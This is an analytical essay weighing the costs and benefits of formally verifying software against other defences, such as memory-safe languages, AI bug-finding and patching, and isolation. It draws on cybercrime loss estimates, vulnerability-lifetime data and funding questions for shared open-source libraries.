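Lukosiute and colleagues give a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which seems about right for a calculation like this. Their estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. The best-known estimate, $10.5 trillion for 2025, is above that range and equals about a tenth of the world's output. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) attributes it to the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that security vendors may inflate such figures for publicity.

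Bradley and Sastry's estimate is about prevention. They expect translating 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust to save $2 billion, and give four inputs:

- an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average;
- fixing a flaw costs $3,000;
- attackers exploit 0.5 percent of flaws;
- 70 percent of flaws are memory errors.

The average flaw therefore costs 0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000. They don't say how many flaws they assume, but a saving of $2 billion implies about 106,000, or roughly one per thousand lines. That rate is plausible for C and C++: *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep 2025) reports that Android's code in those languages has historically had about one memory-safety vulnerability per thousand lines.

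The plan would save an estimated $20 per line on a budget of about $1 per line, so it looks excellent even if the estimate is several times too high. If full verification also prevented the other 30 percent of flaws, the benefit would rise to about $29 per line, which is what the xv6 proof cost before upkeep. On these numbers, fully verifying an average library would cost slightly more than it saved, and doing it by hand would cost far more.

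However, few libraries are average. Heartbleed cost at least 100 times as much as Bradley and Sastry's typical incident. Equifax, a consumer credit company, paid at least $1.8 billion after a data breach, the sum of the short-term costs, settlements and court-ordered security work reported in CSIS's *Who Pays?*. When a few flaws cause most of the damage, choosing the right libraries to verify matters more than a modest change in the cost of verification.

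Google's count for Chromium supports the estimate that memory errors make up 70 percent of vulnerabilities, according to ThreatDown, a security vendor's site. But that estimate applies to programs written mainly in C and C++. In Android, the share fell from 76 percent in 2019 to below 20 percent by 2025, as developers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages. The 70 percent figure also doesn't measure the share of successful attacks or financial losses that memory errors cause.

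### What a proof about code can't prevent

Most of the $200 billion that individuals lose goes to fraud. Verifying the browser would not help a shopper who pays for goods that never arrive. But some fraud begins with data stolen from a company's computers, so verification could indirectly prevent a little of it.

Many attacks on companies don't need a coding mistake either. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) lists four incidents from about one week and argues that in each one the code did what its developers had written it to do. The company sells formal modelling, and a proof would have helped in some of its examples more than in others:

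| Target | What went wrong | Would a proof about the code have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, a web hosting company | An outside AI tool had too much access | No |
| Bitwarden, a password manager | A compromised dependency added a backdoor | Only if someone checked that the released file was the verified one |
| Lovable, an AI app builder | Any user could read any other user's projects | Probably, if the specification had said who may read what |
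| KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project | Attackers compromised the one outside verifier it relied on and had it sign a forged message, costing $292 million | No |

Runtime Verification argues that writing a specification would still have helped, because it forces people to list everything the system trusts. KelpDAO's developers would have had to write down that a single verifier could approve any transfer. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* offers some evidence for this. It describes a cryptocurrency project where writing the specification exposed a rounding error and a safety check that could lock out a legitimate participant. Both were found before anyone had attempted a proof, so cheaper proofs don't make this benefit any larger.

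Cryptocurrency also provides the only figure here for the share of losses caused by flaws in code. Nethermind attributes 15 to 20 percent of about $3.5 billion in 2025 losses to such flaws, or roughly $500 million to $700 million. Most of the rest came from causes such as stolen keys and social engineering (tricking people into giving attackers access). Nethermind believes the whole industry spends less than $100 million a year on formal verification, and concludes that spending more would pay off.

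That conclusion needs another step, because the value of the next proof depends on how much loss it would prevent. In November 2025, attackers took about $128 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange protocol, although parts of it had been formally verified. That theft accounts for around a fifth of the year's losses from flaws in code. Nethermind, which acknowledges that it also sells verification, recommends it only for a narrow range of components.

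If the same 15 to 20 percent applied to the $200 billion that businesses and governments lose, flaws in code would cost them $30 billion to $40 billion a year. If memory errors accounted for 70 percent of that, they would cost $21 billion to $28 billion. Both percentages come from other settings, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Proofs of memory safety would save less than that figure, since some attackers would switch to other methods and many organisations would be slow to install the verified versions. Even so, preventing 1 percent of the estimated loss from memory errors would be worth over $200 million a year, which is more than Theorem's entire forecast for Nix.

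### Whether old code is the right target

There is a good argument for spending the money on new code instead. Google (2024) found that vulnerabilities become rarer as code ages, because people gradually find and fix them. If the average flaw survives λ years, the density of flaws after t years is

> d(t) = d(0) × e^(−t/λ)

In Android and Chromium, the average lifetime of a vulnerability, λ, is about 2.5 years, so new code has e² ≈ 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. A broader study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which reduce the factor to 3.4. Google therefore left most of Android's old code alone and wrote new code in memory-safe languages. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, even though most of the code was still in unsafe languages.

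The new code also saved engineers work in ways that proving old code correct cannot. Vander Stoep reports that Google's engineers spend 25 percent less time reviewing changes in Rust than similar changes in C++, and that they withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

However, the formula has a weakness, because researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only if someone eventually finds it. The data therefore omit flaws that neither people nor fuzzers could find, and AI is now finding some of these. In February 2026, Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* quoted Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 had found severe flaws in some of the world's most heavily fuzzed programs, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades.

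Public records show the same thing on a larger scale. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 300,000 published vulnerabilities. From July to October 2026, monthly reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times their 2025 level. But most of that increase follows the general surge in reports. Among bugs with a known age, the share of old ones rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for 2 to 3 percent of records.

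AI has therefore weakened the case for ignoring old code more than the case for securing new code first. A new line is still more likely to contain a flaw, and it is easier to secure while its developers are working on it. But there is far more old code, and attackers can search it with the same AI models. If a program has nine old lines for every new one, and a new line is 7.4 times as likely to be flawed as an old one, the old code still contains 55 percent of the flaws.

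### Cheaper ways to reduce the same harm

Money spent on proof could also be spent on using AI to find and patch individual bugs. At Bradley and Sastry's $3,000 per fix, the $196,000 cost of the xv6 proof would pay for 65 fixes, not counting the cost of finding the bugs. The proof uncovered eleven bugs. Someone who only wanted to fix those would have done better to spend the money on bug-finding.

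How well that works over a whole program depends on how many bugs it has. If severe flaws are rare, AI may soon find nearly all of them, and a proof would add little. If they are plentiful, maintainers can fix hundreds and still leave many for attackers. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that these flaws are running out. They also cite older studies that disagree, one finding no clear drop in flaws in mature software and another finding a decline in flaws in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

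Fixing bugs is slower than finding them, and not only for Glasswing. Maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the reports that Lbath and colleagues classify as bulk, compared with 58 to 94 percent of carefully selected ones. One of the bulk programmes predates AI bug-finding, so AI is not the only cause of the low fix rates. Selecting reports takes effort. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

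AI can also write the patches, though their quality varies. OpenAI says its model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a study in which half of the AI-written patches didn't work. In another programme, maintainers accepted 69 percent of the patches.

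A third approach is to isolate risky components, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the rest. Chrome's Site Isolation, for example, keeps different websites in separate processes. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for this and other defences:

| Defence | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Memory errors fell from 76% to below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities | Strong |
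| Isolation | Reports of one type of Chrome bug fell from nine to two in six months | Moderate |
| Scanning one's own code with AI | Three vendors shipped many times more fixes | Moderate |
| AI patches with human review | Maintainers merged most of the patches in two projects | Moderate |
| Proofs written with AI | Crash-freedom for 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Weak |

The grade for proofs is a little low, since anyone with the files can recheck them. But buyers are paying for fewer successful attacks, and nobody has yet shown that the proofs reduced the number. Lbath and colleagues also found no test of any of these defences against an attacker using AI.

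Vander Stoep says that isolation layers such as sandboxing have slowed both programs and developers, and still give insufficient assurance. But they can be valuable. Android's developers caught its only known memory-safety vulnerability in Rust before release, and it would have been harmless on most devices anyway because the system's memory allocator puts inaccessible regions around large blocks of memory.

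A verified kernel that confines each program limits the damage from flaws in millions of lines of unverified code. Nethermind similarly argues for verifying small components that many others trust, because one proof then protects everything built on them. By this reasoning, KVM and Firecracker, which isolate cloud customers from one another, are better candidates for verification than most applications of the same size.

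### Who pays for shared libraries

Shared open-source libraries have the same advantage, but no single user has much reason to pay for verifying them. Suppose 10,000 companies use a library and a proof would save each of them $200 over five years. The total benefit is $2 million, well above the $356,000 cost, but no company would spend that much to save $200. Each would rather wait for another to pay. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that this free-rider problem will persist even if AI makes proofs much cheaper.

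The maintainers usually can't pay either. Bradley and Sastry give the example of Dnsmasq, a networking program included in Android, most versions of Linux and many home routers. It had one primary maintainer in 2017, when researchers disclosed flaws that let attackers run their own code on affected devices. Cryptocurrency projects have a more direct financial reason to verify their code, because a flaw can lose their customers' money. Aave, a lending project, has committed to letting formal verification shape all its major development, according to Nethermind.

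There is some money for shared software, but little of it is specifically for proofs:

- The OpenAI Foundation has said it will commit up to billions of dollars to making society more resilient to AI, which could include verification.
- Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024, to help Rust work alongside older languages.
- Bradley and Sastry want the US government to provide $50 million to $75 million over five years for their translation project, and technology companies to cover 30 to 40 percent of the cost. This is a proposal, and neither has agreed to it.

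They also suggest that government purchasing rules should favour memory-safe software, which would give vendors a reason to pay for the work themselves. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on reviewing and fixing flaws than on finding more.

A funder who chooses proofs also has to budget for keeping them up to date. At $32,000 per library per year, doing this for 123 libraries would cost about $3.9 million a year for as long as people use the libraries.
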